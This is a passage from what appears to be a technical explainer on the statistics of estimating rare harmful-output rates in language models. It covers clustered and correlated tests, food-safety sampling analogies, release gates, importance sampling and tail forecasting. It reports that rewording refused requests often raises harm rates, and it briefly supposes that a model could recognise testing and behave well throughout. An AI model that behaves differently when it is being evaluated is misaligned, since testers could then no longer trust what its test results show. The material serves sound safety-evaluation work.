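Results are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in any order, which is a weaker condition than independence. With a uniform prior and 3,000 clean responses, the chance that the next response is harmful is one in 3,002. If it is harmful, the chance that the following response is also harmful nearly doubles, because the developer now has reason to think the rate is higher. The two responses are therefore not independent for someone who doesn't know the rate, but they are exchangeable, since a harmful response followed by a harmless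 one is as probable as the reverse.

Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable series of yes-or-no results behaves as if someone had drawn a rate from a prior and then produced independent results at that rate. This theorem justifies the beta updates used so far, provided the responses are exchangeable.

With ten responses per prompt, the 3,000 responses can't be treated as one long exchangeable series, although the prompts are exchangeable with each other. The developer could swap two responses to the same prompt, or swap two whole sets of ten, without changing the probability of the data. Swapping individual responses between prompts can change it, because two harmful responses to one prompt are more likely than one harmful response to each of two prompts.

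Templates have much the same effect as reused prompts. If a tester writes one scenario and varies the names and details to make 25 prompts, and one version fails to fool a model, most of the others will probably fail too. An adaptive campaign is a single trial. Kaur counts a second campaign as another independent trial only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

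### The effective number of responses

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. Label each harmful response 1 and each harmless one 0, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the labels of two responses in the same cluster. For a cluster of m responses and a harmful-output rate p, the number of harmful responses has the variance:

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent responses. The part inside them, the design effect, is the factor by which clustering increases it. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

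n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Even a small correlation between responses in the same cluster can substantially reduce the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25. A test with 3,000 responses would then have an effective sample size of about 1,580 or 880, respectively.

In the extreme case, all ten responses to each of 300 prompts are the same. This can happen if the developer sets the model to always choose the most likely next word. Then ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 300. If all the responses are harmless, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the harmful-output rate. With 3,000 fresh prompts, the bound would be about 0.1%.

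A clean test can't be used to estimate ρ, because it contains no harmful responses to check for clustering. The developer has to estimate ρ from other models or from a broader definition of harm, or else assume the worst. If the prompts are independent, the worst case is simple to handle. The developer counts prompts instead of responses, and calls a prompt bad if any of its ten responses is harmful. After 300 clean prompts, the share of bad prompts is probably below 1%, and the harmful-output rate can't be higher than that share.

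Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only an approximation, since the design effect describes the variance and not the chance of a clean result. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model instead, in which each cluster has its own rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all m responses in a cluster are harmless is:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

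For a rate of one in 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.009 and b is 8.991. The chance that 300 clusters of ten are all clean is then 12%, compared with 5% for 3,000 independent responses. Using the effective sample size of 1,580 would give 21%. The chance also depends on how rates are spread across prompts, even when ρ is the same. If one prompt in ten produced ten identical responses and the others produced independent ones, ρ would again be 0.1, but the chance of a clean result would be 6.5%.

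Repeating prompts can still be worthwhile if new prompts are expensive. For a fixed budget, the number of responses per prompt that gives the most precise estimate of the rate is √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], where C is the cost of a new prompt and c is the cost of generating and grading one response. If an expert's prompt costs 100 times as much as a response, the best number is 10 for ρ = 0.5 and 30 for ρ = 0.1. If prompts come free from usage records, the developer should use each one once.

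### Four cases out of 328 prompts

A reader can make these corrections only if the developer reports what it counted. Kaur's example of an unclear report is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic summarized the model and its tests. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts held back from training. In four cases, the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If Anthropic counted prompts, the rate is 4 out of 328, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

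But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If it flagged a prompt whenever at least one of the five responses was harmful, the total could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. Users receive individual responses, so a release decision needs the rate per response. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which is a sign of clustering but not enough to estimate ρ.

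Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced models. They included only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total, and none gave enough information to judge how far the results depended on each other. Kaur proposes that developers report the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt and ρ, along with an exact interval for the raw counts and a second interval from a model that allows for clustering.

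### Clusters of bacteria

Food inspectors have the same difficulty, even though a batch is by definition produced under uniform conditions. Bacteria often reach food after the heating step, through a dirty filling machine or a drop of water, and powder doesn't mix as thoroughly as milk. *Distributions of microorganisms in foods and their impact on food safety* (Jongenburger, 2012) describes how spilled water in a factory could contain a billion bacteria per millilitre after one night. If a droplet fell into the powder, it would leave a dense cluster even if 99% of the bacteria died.

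In January 2007, a manufacturer produced a batch of about 22,000 kilograms of infant formula between 4 a.m. and midnight. It tested ten 10-gram samples, found no Cronobacter and released the batch. Several months later, inspectors found the bacterium in a package filled at about 10 p.m., and the manufacturer recalled the product. Jongenburger and her colleagues then examined 415 samples of 333 grams each and detected no Cronobacter in 58% of them, although some of the rest were heavily contaminated. They also tested 2,290 one-gram samples and found clusters in only eight, the largest of which contained 560 cells.

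If bacteria were scattered singly and at random, the number in a sample would follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of one bacterium per sample, 37% of samples would contain none. To allow for clustering, analysts let the average itself vary from sample to sample. If it follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape k, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, and a sample contains no bacteria with probability (1 + 1/k)⁻ᵏ. For k = 0.1, this is 79%. The food has just as many bacteria, but more than twice as many samples contain none. The beta-binomial model does the same for prompts by letting the rate of harmful output vary.

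Jongenburger found that the negative binomial and a similar distribution, the Poisson-lognormal, best fitted batches with low counts. According to the review *Cronobacter Species in the Built Food Production Environment*, international risk assessments had assumed a plain Poisson distribution for Cronobacter in infant formula, which later work showed was inadequate. Ricci and colleagues point out that many standard tools for designing sampling plans still assume evenly spread contamination.

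Another remedy is to count clusters instead of bacteria. Von Westerholt and colleagues did this in the calculation described earlier, so their results are in clusters per tonne. A laboratory test is positive whether a sample contains one cell or 500, so the number of cells in a cluster hardly matters. Their paper cites an analysis of eleven contaminated lots in which the clusters were randomly distributed. Similarly, an AI evaluation can count prompts instead of responses. Either method fails if the units it counts are themselves clustered.

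### Spreading the samples out

Where the clusters are randomly distributed, the posterior after a clean result depends only on the total weight of powder tested. Von Westerholt and colleagues got the same posterior from thirty clean samples of 10 grams as from three of 100 grams. In the recalled batch, however, contamination varied over the day, and Jongenburger found that taking more, smaller samples of the same total weight detected it better. *Simulation Evaluation of Power of Sampling Plans to Detect Cronobacter* similarly found that dividing 300 grams into 30 or more samples brought the chance of accepting the recalled batch below 1%. But even a plan with 180 samples of 25 grams would accept the study's ordinary batch more than half the time.

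Where the samples come from also matters. Wesolek and Roudot (2012), in *Defining food sampling strategies for chemical risk assessment*, give the example of an inspector who takes three apples from the back of a truck when the contaminated ones are in the middle. Even careful laboratory analysis of those three apples cannot correct for where they were taken.

Sampling at regular intervals works better than random sampling if the contamination is in one block. Suppose the inspector takes n samples, the block is as long as the interval between samples, and any sample from the block will test positive. Regular sampling always hits the block exactly once. Each randomly placed sample misses it with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for large n. In Jongenburger's calculations, 37 percentage points was also the largest advantage of regular over random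 sampling. But regular sampling can fail completely if the contamination is regular too, for example if one of several filling nozzles is dirty and the inspector always samples from another. For such cases, Jongenburger suggests stratified random sampling, in which the inspector divides the production time into periods and samples at random within each.

*A Validated Preharvest Sampling Simulation*, a study of contamination in fields of leafy vegetables, found that taking many samples at random locations performed well. A developer can do the same by dividing the prompts it expects in deployment by topic and language, then drawing many different prompts at random from each group. A thousand variations on one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, cover only a small part of that range, just as a thousand apples from the back of a truck cover only part of the load.

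### When more clean tests lower confidence

The design effect requires a value for ρ, but an assessor may be unsure whether the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt in the prior and uses conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-prior method described earlier.

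Their model of dependent tests has two unknowns. One is the probability x that a test fails, and the other is the probability λ (lambda) that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in runs, and so do successes. The probability of n successes in a row is:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

For independent tests, this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, the part in square brackets equals 1, so the whole expression is 1 − x for any number of tests. The system then either passes every test or fails every test. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

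In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who wants to show that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor is 75% sure that the system is ten times better than that, with a failure rate of at most one in 100,000. Let θ be this 75%, ε the rate of one in 100,000, b the limit of one in 10,000, and φ the assessor's probability that the tests are positively correlated. If negative correlation is ruled out, the worst prior gives:

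confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

The three terms in the denominator correspond to a good system, a bad system with independent tests, and a bad system with perfectly correlated tests. The table shows the results for φ = 0 and φ = 5%. In the last column, the assessor's 75% is confidence that the system has no faults at all, so ε is zero.

| Tests, all clean | Tests certainly independent | 5% chance of correlation | 5% chance of correlation, possibly no faults |
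|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

In the middle column, confidence rises to about 90% and then falls towards zero, although the system never fails. Early on, the clean tests are mostly evidence against the possibility that the system is bad and its tests are independent. Once they have practically ruled that out, the remaining possibilities are a good system and a bad one whose tests are perfectly correlated. A good system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would be expected to fail about five times in 500,000 independent tests, so a clean record of that length is more likely if the tests could never have revealed a failure.

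Salako and Zhao suggest several ways in which test responses could fail to be independent. The test cases may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the checker may miss failures. Language models add another possibility, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well throughout. Kaur notes that every response would then reflect a single choice by the model, which limits what testers can learn from any number of responses.

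The fall in confidence depends on the worst prior, which, as with the self-driving cars, places the whole 75% at the highest rate allowed, here one in 100,000. An assessor who thinks the rate could well be far lower would find a long clean record less surprising. The last column shows the limiting case, in which a system may have no faults. Confidence then never falls, but it levels off at 94% because a perfect system and perfectly correlated tests would give the same results. This case suits a simple shutdown system better than a language model, whose rate of harmful output is unlikely to be exactly zero.

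A few failures can help build confidence, because a system that passes some tests and fails others can't have perfectly correlated results. After a failure, enough further successes can eventually bring confidence close to 100%. The number needed is very large, though, and the assessor's initial beliefs may be too weak for any number to be enough. If the failures are isolated and the initial probability of positive correlation is at least θ, conservative confidence stays at zero permanently.

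Doubts about independence can greatly weaken a claim, even without long test runs. Salako and Zhao calculated that after 100,000 clean tests, the 99% bound on the failure rate would be 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests were known to be independent. Allowing for possible positive correlation raised the bound to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher. Allowing for possible negative correlation made almost no difference, because a system that alternates between failure and success would have failed early in the tests.

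The effect is noticeable even in a test of ordinary length. In the earlier table, the developer who started out 50% sure that the rate was at most one in 10,000 became 94% sure that it was at most one in 1,000 after 3,000 clean responses. With a 5% chance that responses are perfectly correlated, that confidence drops to 84%, and after 30,000 clean responses it would be only 33%. More of the same tests can't raise it to 95%. The developer would have to test the pessimistic explanations directly, for example by checking whether the same procedure finds harmful outputs in a model known to produce them.

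### Passing several related tests

Correlation also matters when a release gate combines several tests. In *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, October 2026), each test is a whole benchmark scored pass or fail, and all the tests are imperfect indicators of whether a model meets the same requirement. Pollanen calculated how far a developer who requires a model to pass every test could trust the models that pass, and how many good models the gate would reject.

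In the main example, a flawed model has a 30% chance of passing any one test and a good model has a 95% chance. There are 1,000 flawed candidates and ten good ones, and the developer wants 99% of the models that pass to be good. If the tests are independent, eight are enough. On average, about 0.07 of the flawed models (1,000 × 0.3⁸) and 6.6 of the good ones (10 × 0.95⁸) pass all eight.

Pollanen modeled dependence by giving each candidate a hidden score on every test, made up of a factor common to all the tests and random noise that is separate for each test. For a flawed model, the common factor reflects how hard its flaw is to detect with this kind of test. The table shows how many tests a gate needs if candidates must pass them all.

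| Correlation between hidden scores | Tests needed for 99% | Good models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

A flaw that escapes several similar tests will probably escape the next one too, so each additional test catches fewer of the remaining flawed models. Each test also gives good models another chance to fail. Pollanen proved that as the developer adds tests, the share of passing models that are good approaches 100%, but the share of good models that pass approaches zero.

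A more lenient gate can avoid this if the tests are nearly independent. With 20 independent tests, a developer can reach the 99% target by requiring only 15 passes, and nearly every good model gets through. At a correlation of 0.1, the gate has to require 19 of 20 passes, which keeps 74% of good models. With 40 tests at that correlation, requiring 34 passes is enough and keeps 97%. At 0.3, no gate with up to 40 tests reaches the target. With 80 tests, the only gate that reaches it requires all 80 passes and rejects 72% of good models. Pollanen recommends using the most lenient gate that meets the target and, if no gate does, reporting that instead of using the strictest one. This applies only to tests of a common requirement, because a model that fails a test for help with weapons shouldn't be able to make up for it by passing tests for insults.

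The number of tests needed and the pass rate for good models also depend on the proportion of candidates that are flawed. If good and flawed candidates were equally common, four independent tests would be enough to meet the 99% target, and 81% of good models would pass. A developer whose earlier training has removed most flawed versions can therefore use far fewer tests.

Guessing the correlation is risky. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 candidate models, of which ten are good, and requires each to pass all 12 tests. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects 94% of the models that pass to be good. If the true correlation is 0.4, only 62% are good, and the expected number of flawed models that pass rises from 0.4 to 4.3. Requiring only 11 passes would have lowered the share of good models less, to 79% at the assumed correlation of 0.2.

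Developers can't get the missing figure from public leaderboards. Test scores rise and fall together partly because some models are better than others, whereas Pollanen's correlation is within a group of models that are all good or all flawed. Estimating it requires candidates whose true status is known. A developer could instead skip the model of hidden scores and measure directly how often known flawed candidates pass the gate. But for the 99% target with 1,000 flawed candidates to every ten good ones, a shortlist of 20 possible gates and a gate known to keep at least 30% of good models, Pollanen calculated that the developer would have to test about 221,000 flawed candidates without any passing. Versions saved during the same training run would not automatically count as separate candidates, because they are correlated too.

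## Harm rates that differ from prompt to prompt

The per-prompt rate, r(x), is the probability that a response to one fixed prompt x is harmful. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. The same prompt may get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. If w(x) is the share of all use that consists of prompt x, the harmful-output rate is the average of the per-prompt rates:

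p = Σ w(x) r(x), over all prompts x

The tests described so far estimate p. The design effect corrects them for repeated prompts, but it doesn't show how dangerous each prompt is. This information matters a great deal when users can choose what to ask.

### One average, two models

Suppose an even model has a harm rate of one in 100,000 on every prompt, while a patchy model has a harm rate of 10% on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Both have an average harm rate of one in 100,000.

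| | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of any harm from 100,000 randomly drawn prompts | 63% | 63% |
| Share of prompts with a rate above 1% | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of any harm from sending the worst prompt 20 times | 0.02% | 88% |

The last row is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, with r equal to 0.00001 for the even model and 0.1 for the patchy one.

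A developer needs only the average harm rate if users send prompts independently and the harm is proportional to the number of harmful responses. On ten million prompts a day, each model would produce about 100 harmful responses. The expected-loss rule and the predictive rule would therefore each lead to the same decision for both models.

The tail, meaning the few prompts with the highest rates, matters when someone is trying to get a harmful output and needs only one. A person who wants instructions for a weapon can send a prompt that might work again and again, or post it where others will copy it. Copying also raises the prompt's share of use, w(x), and so raises the average rate. The tail also matters if the bad prompts come mostly from one group, such as speakers of a language that the safety training covered poorly. Those users would encounter harm at a rate far above the average.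 But a model whose harmful outputs are concentrated in a few prompts may be easier to repair, because a developer who finds those prompts can block them or train the model on them.

A low average harm rate p limits how many prompts can have a high rate. The share of prompts with a rate of τ or more can't exceed p/τ, since those prompts alone would otherwise push the average above p. After 3,000 harmless responses to fresh prompts, a developer with a uniform prior is 95% sure that p is below one in 1,000, and therefore that fewer than 1% of prompts have a rate of 10% or more. But 1% of ten million daily prompts is 100,000. Lowering the limit from 1% to one prompt in a million would take about 30 million harmless responses.

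### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured per-prompt harm rates by repeated sampling. They sent each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, 10,000 times to each of five small open models. They added no tricks for getting around safeguards. Another language model graded the responses. For comparison, they also took one response per request with the model set to always choose the most likely next word.

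| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with any harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries. A very persistent user would have succeeded on that share of requests, but the chance that any single response is harmful is a different quantity. The figure also doesn't measure harm in ordinary use, since few people send requests like these. Grading errors may have inflated it, because even rare false alarms add up over more than three million responses per model. It may also miss some requests that can produce harm, since a request with no harmful responses in 10,000 could still have a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

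Single responses were also a poor basis for comparing models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe with one response per request, but with 10,000 responses per request, the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully was ten percentage points higher.

The wording of a request also made a large difference to the estimated harm rate. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

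The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so a fresh test is a fairer check. For each request in a subset of 100, Angell and colleagues drew 100 new responses to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. A user may therefore be more likely to get a harmful response by rewording a refused request than by repeating it, and a tester who measures one wording precisely learns little about the others.

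### Making rare responses common

Even 10,000 responses give only a rough estimate of a low rate. If ten of them are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues got more precise estimates from fewer responses by using importance sampling. This method samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the difference between that distribution and the original.

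Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model under test gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for an altered version of the model. Let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by Q gives:

r(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(y) = Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × h(y), over all responses y

The right-hand side is an average over the altered version's responses. A tester can therefore draw k responses from the altered version and estimate the original model's rate as:

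r̂(x) = (1/k) Σ [P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)] h(yᵢ), over i = 1, …, k

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered version gives it once in five. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 responses from the altered version, the tester expects about 100 occurrences, which give an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. The original model would produce no such response in 95% of tests of that size.

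Angell and colleagues made the altered versions by adjusting each model's internal activity so that it refused less often, then blending the result with the original to keep the two similar. Estimates from 1,000 altered responses per request mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 responses. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling, and the reduction was larger for rarer behaviour.

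The estimate can be misleading when the original model produces a kind of harm that the altered version hardly ever does. Suppose half of the one-in-10,000 rate consists of responses that the altered version gives only once in 100,000 times. A sample of 500 will miss them 199 times out of 200, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. When the sample does include one, that response has a weight of 5 and adds 1 percentage point to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but a typical one is too low, and the sample contains no sign of the error.

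Direct counts can reveal the problem only where harmful responses are common enough to count. Angell and colleagues excluded from their comparison any request with no harmful response among the 10,000 responses. The agreement is therefore untested for their lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request.

The method also requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to build the altered version and to calculate P. A developer has these weights, but an outside tester who can only send prompts does not.

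### Looking for the bad prompts

Evaluators can also apply importance sampling to prompts, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three language models on arithmetic word problems, using templates with about 100,000 variants each. Their program learned which variants tended to cause errors, sampled those more often, and weighted each result by P(x)/Q(x), where P is the variant's share of the full set and Q its share of the sample. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

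The saving was possible because the models' errors were concentrated in certain variants. For one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved a single fraction, 2/7. Kim and colleagues counted an error only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out one-off slips and makes errors look more concentrated. Harmful responses may be less regular than arithmetic mistakes. Kim and colleagues also knew the exact probability of every variant, whereas a developer has no complete list of the prompts that people will send.

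In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of runaway responses of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by splitting this rare event into several more common ones. They started with 1,000 random prompts, kept the 10% whose responses came closest to the event, made variations of those prompts, and repeated the process. Three steps with a probability of one in ten each correspond to an event with a probability of one in 1,000. With 3,700 prompts, they estimated a probability of about 3 in 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting.

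This approach needs a measure of how close a response came to the event, such as the response's length. A grader that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't provide one. The estimates also depended heavily on how Eshra and colleagues generated the random prompts, and the researchers warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) develops related methods for complete responses and analyzes the methods' errors.

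### Extrapolating from the highest rates

A developer who has measured the harm rates of 1,000 prompts may want to know the highest rate among the next 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this maximum with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

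They first convert each per-prompt rate into a score:

ψ = −log(−log r)

The score rises with r and has no upper or lower limit. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel family, for which the probability that a value exceeds ψ is:

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

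Here μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small, and 1 − e^(−z) is close to z for small z. The logarithm of S is therefore close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the one for which S(ψ) = 1/n. Solving for it gives:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then calculate ψ(n) for the number of prompts expected in deployment and convert ψ(n) back to a rate.

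For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

Small errors in the highest rates measured in the test cause large errors in the forecast. If the rate that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds were about three times higher, at 10^(−3.5), the forecast would be 6.4%. If it were about three times lower, at 10^(−4.5), the forecast would be 0.3%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

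The choice of the Gumbel family rests on an analogy. Larger training runs reduce a language model's prediction error along a similar line, and Jones and colleagues suggest, as intuition rather than proof, that trying more prompts resembles more training because both are a kind of search.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts, then used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence that contained a key fact, which takes far less computation than sampling and grading responses.

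The extreme-value forecast of the highest rate was wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4. The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The extreme-value forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

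The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, although 72% were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny rates, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. In a smaller experiment that sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

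The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this by using the same model and instructions to generate all the prompts about a substance. Real prompts are more varied. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) took prompts labeled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

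With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. For each model, at the deployment size where its forecast was least accurate, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These are worst cases from very small tests. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. First, the ten highest scores vary by chance from one test to another. Second, the true curve of the tail may bend away from the straight line. The third and most troublesome source is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised by a search program. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these attacks, in which case the forecast describes only the milder prompts. A deployment of 891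 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one attack.

The forecast can also be too high, because a straight line keeps rising even if the actual rates level off at some ceiling. In a separate analysis of WildChat prompts, the average forecast for one measure of offensive language was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer can't correct for this by multiplying every forecast by the same safety factor, because the size and direction of the error depend on the behaviour and the number of test prompts.

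Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecasts' squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. In their early runs on real prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies. A gentler form of training avoided this and reduced the squared error about threefold.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest rate among new prompts without assuming a straight line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Their forecasts were accurate, but they randomly divided 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into test and deployment sets. Nearly every request appeared in both sets, so the result shows little about new kinds of requests. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any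 rate above the highest in the test.

### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

The usual measures of error work badly for comparing such methods because the probabilities are tiny. If the true rate is one in a million and a method returns zero, the squared error is 10⁻¹², which looks almost perfect. On a logarithmic scale, the same error is infinite, so a single zero makes the method's average error infinite.

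Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate s, it is:

loss = q^(α − 2) ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = s

The loss is zero only when s equals q. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when s is zero, and the factor in front makes a tenfold error, for example, count about the same at a rate of one in a billion as at one in 100,000. The value of α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. When α is 1.5 and ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both have a loss of 2.96. When α is 2, the loss is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one.

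The ranking of methods depended on the choice of α. Parulekar and Liu compared their own method, whose estimates centred near the truth but were widely scattered, with an older one that tended to overestimate. With α at 1.5, their method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. With α at 2, the older method did better because underestimates were penalised more heavily.

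A developer who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms might therefore choose the older method, unless the estimate feeds into a release rule with a loss ratio. The ratio already accounts for that worry, so an inflated estimate would count it twice. A method that is right on average, with an accurate statement of its scatter, is more useful for such a rule.

The evidence comes from models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial system, and each event was a single next word after random text. The reference values were also uncertain, because Parulekar and Liu used existing results from about 4.3 billion random inputs, among which an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, not as guarantees.

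### From an estimate to a posterior

The binomial formula gives the likelihood of a count of harmful responses, but an importance-sampling estimate or an extrapolation has no such formula. The error depends on whether the altered model covers every kind of harm (for importance sampling) or whether the tail is straight (for extrapolation). If that assumption is wrong, drawing more samples by the same method won't correct the resulting error.

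The easiest case is when each prompt has repeated responses, because the beta update works for a single prompt's rate just as it does for the overall rate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tracks the uncertainty about each prompt and draws further responses for the prompts where they will be most informative. On one benchmark, this more than halved the number of responses needed. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it helped little because the model responded to nearly all the prompts the same way.

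A developer can measure the rates of tested prompts precisely and still not know the rates of untested ones. If a developer measured the patchy model's rates on 1,000 prompts perfectly, there would be a 90% chance that the sample included none of the bad prompts and every measured rate was zero. To estimate the rates of untested prompts, the developer needs a distribution of rates across prompts, like the one Ranta and colleagues fitted to differences between flocks. But a smooth curve fitted to ordinary prompts can easily miss a small group with rates of 10%.

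If a method estimates the overall rate, the developer can treat the estimate as a noisy measurement and use the method's past errors to describe the noise. Suppose the estimate is one in a million, and past errors on the logarithmic scale were centred on zero with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the developer has no other evidence, there is about a 2% chance that the true rate is above one in 10,000. The mean rate, which the expected-loss rule uses, is 14 times the estimate, because a true rate ten times the estimate raises the mean far more than a true rate one-tenth of the estimate lowers it.

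If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude implies a standard deviation of roughly two. The chance of a rate above one in 10,000 is then 16%, and the mean rate is about one in 280, or 3,500 times the estimate. Nearly all of that mean comes from the small chance that the estimate is far too low.

A direct test is good at ruling out a badly wrong estimate. If the developer then draws 3,000 fresh responses and all are harmless, the mean falls from one in 280 to about one in 57,000. A uniform prior would give one in 3,002 after the same test, because it lacks the estimate's evidence that low rates are more plausible. The responses must be new, since any used in the estimate would count twice.

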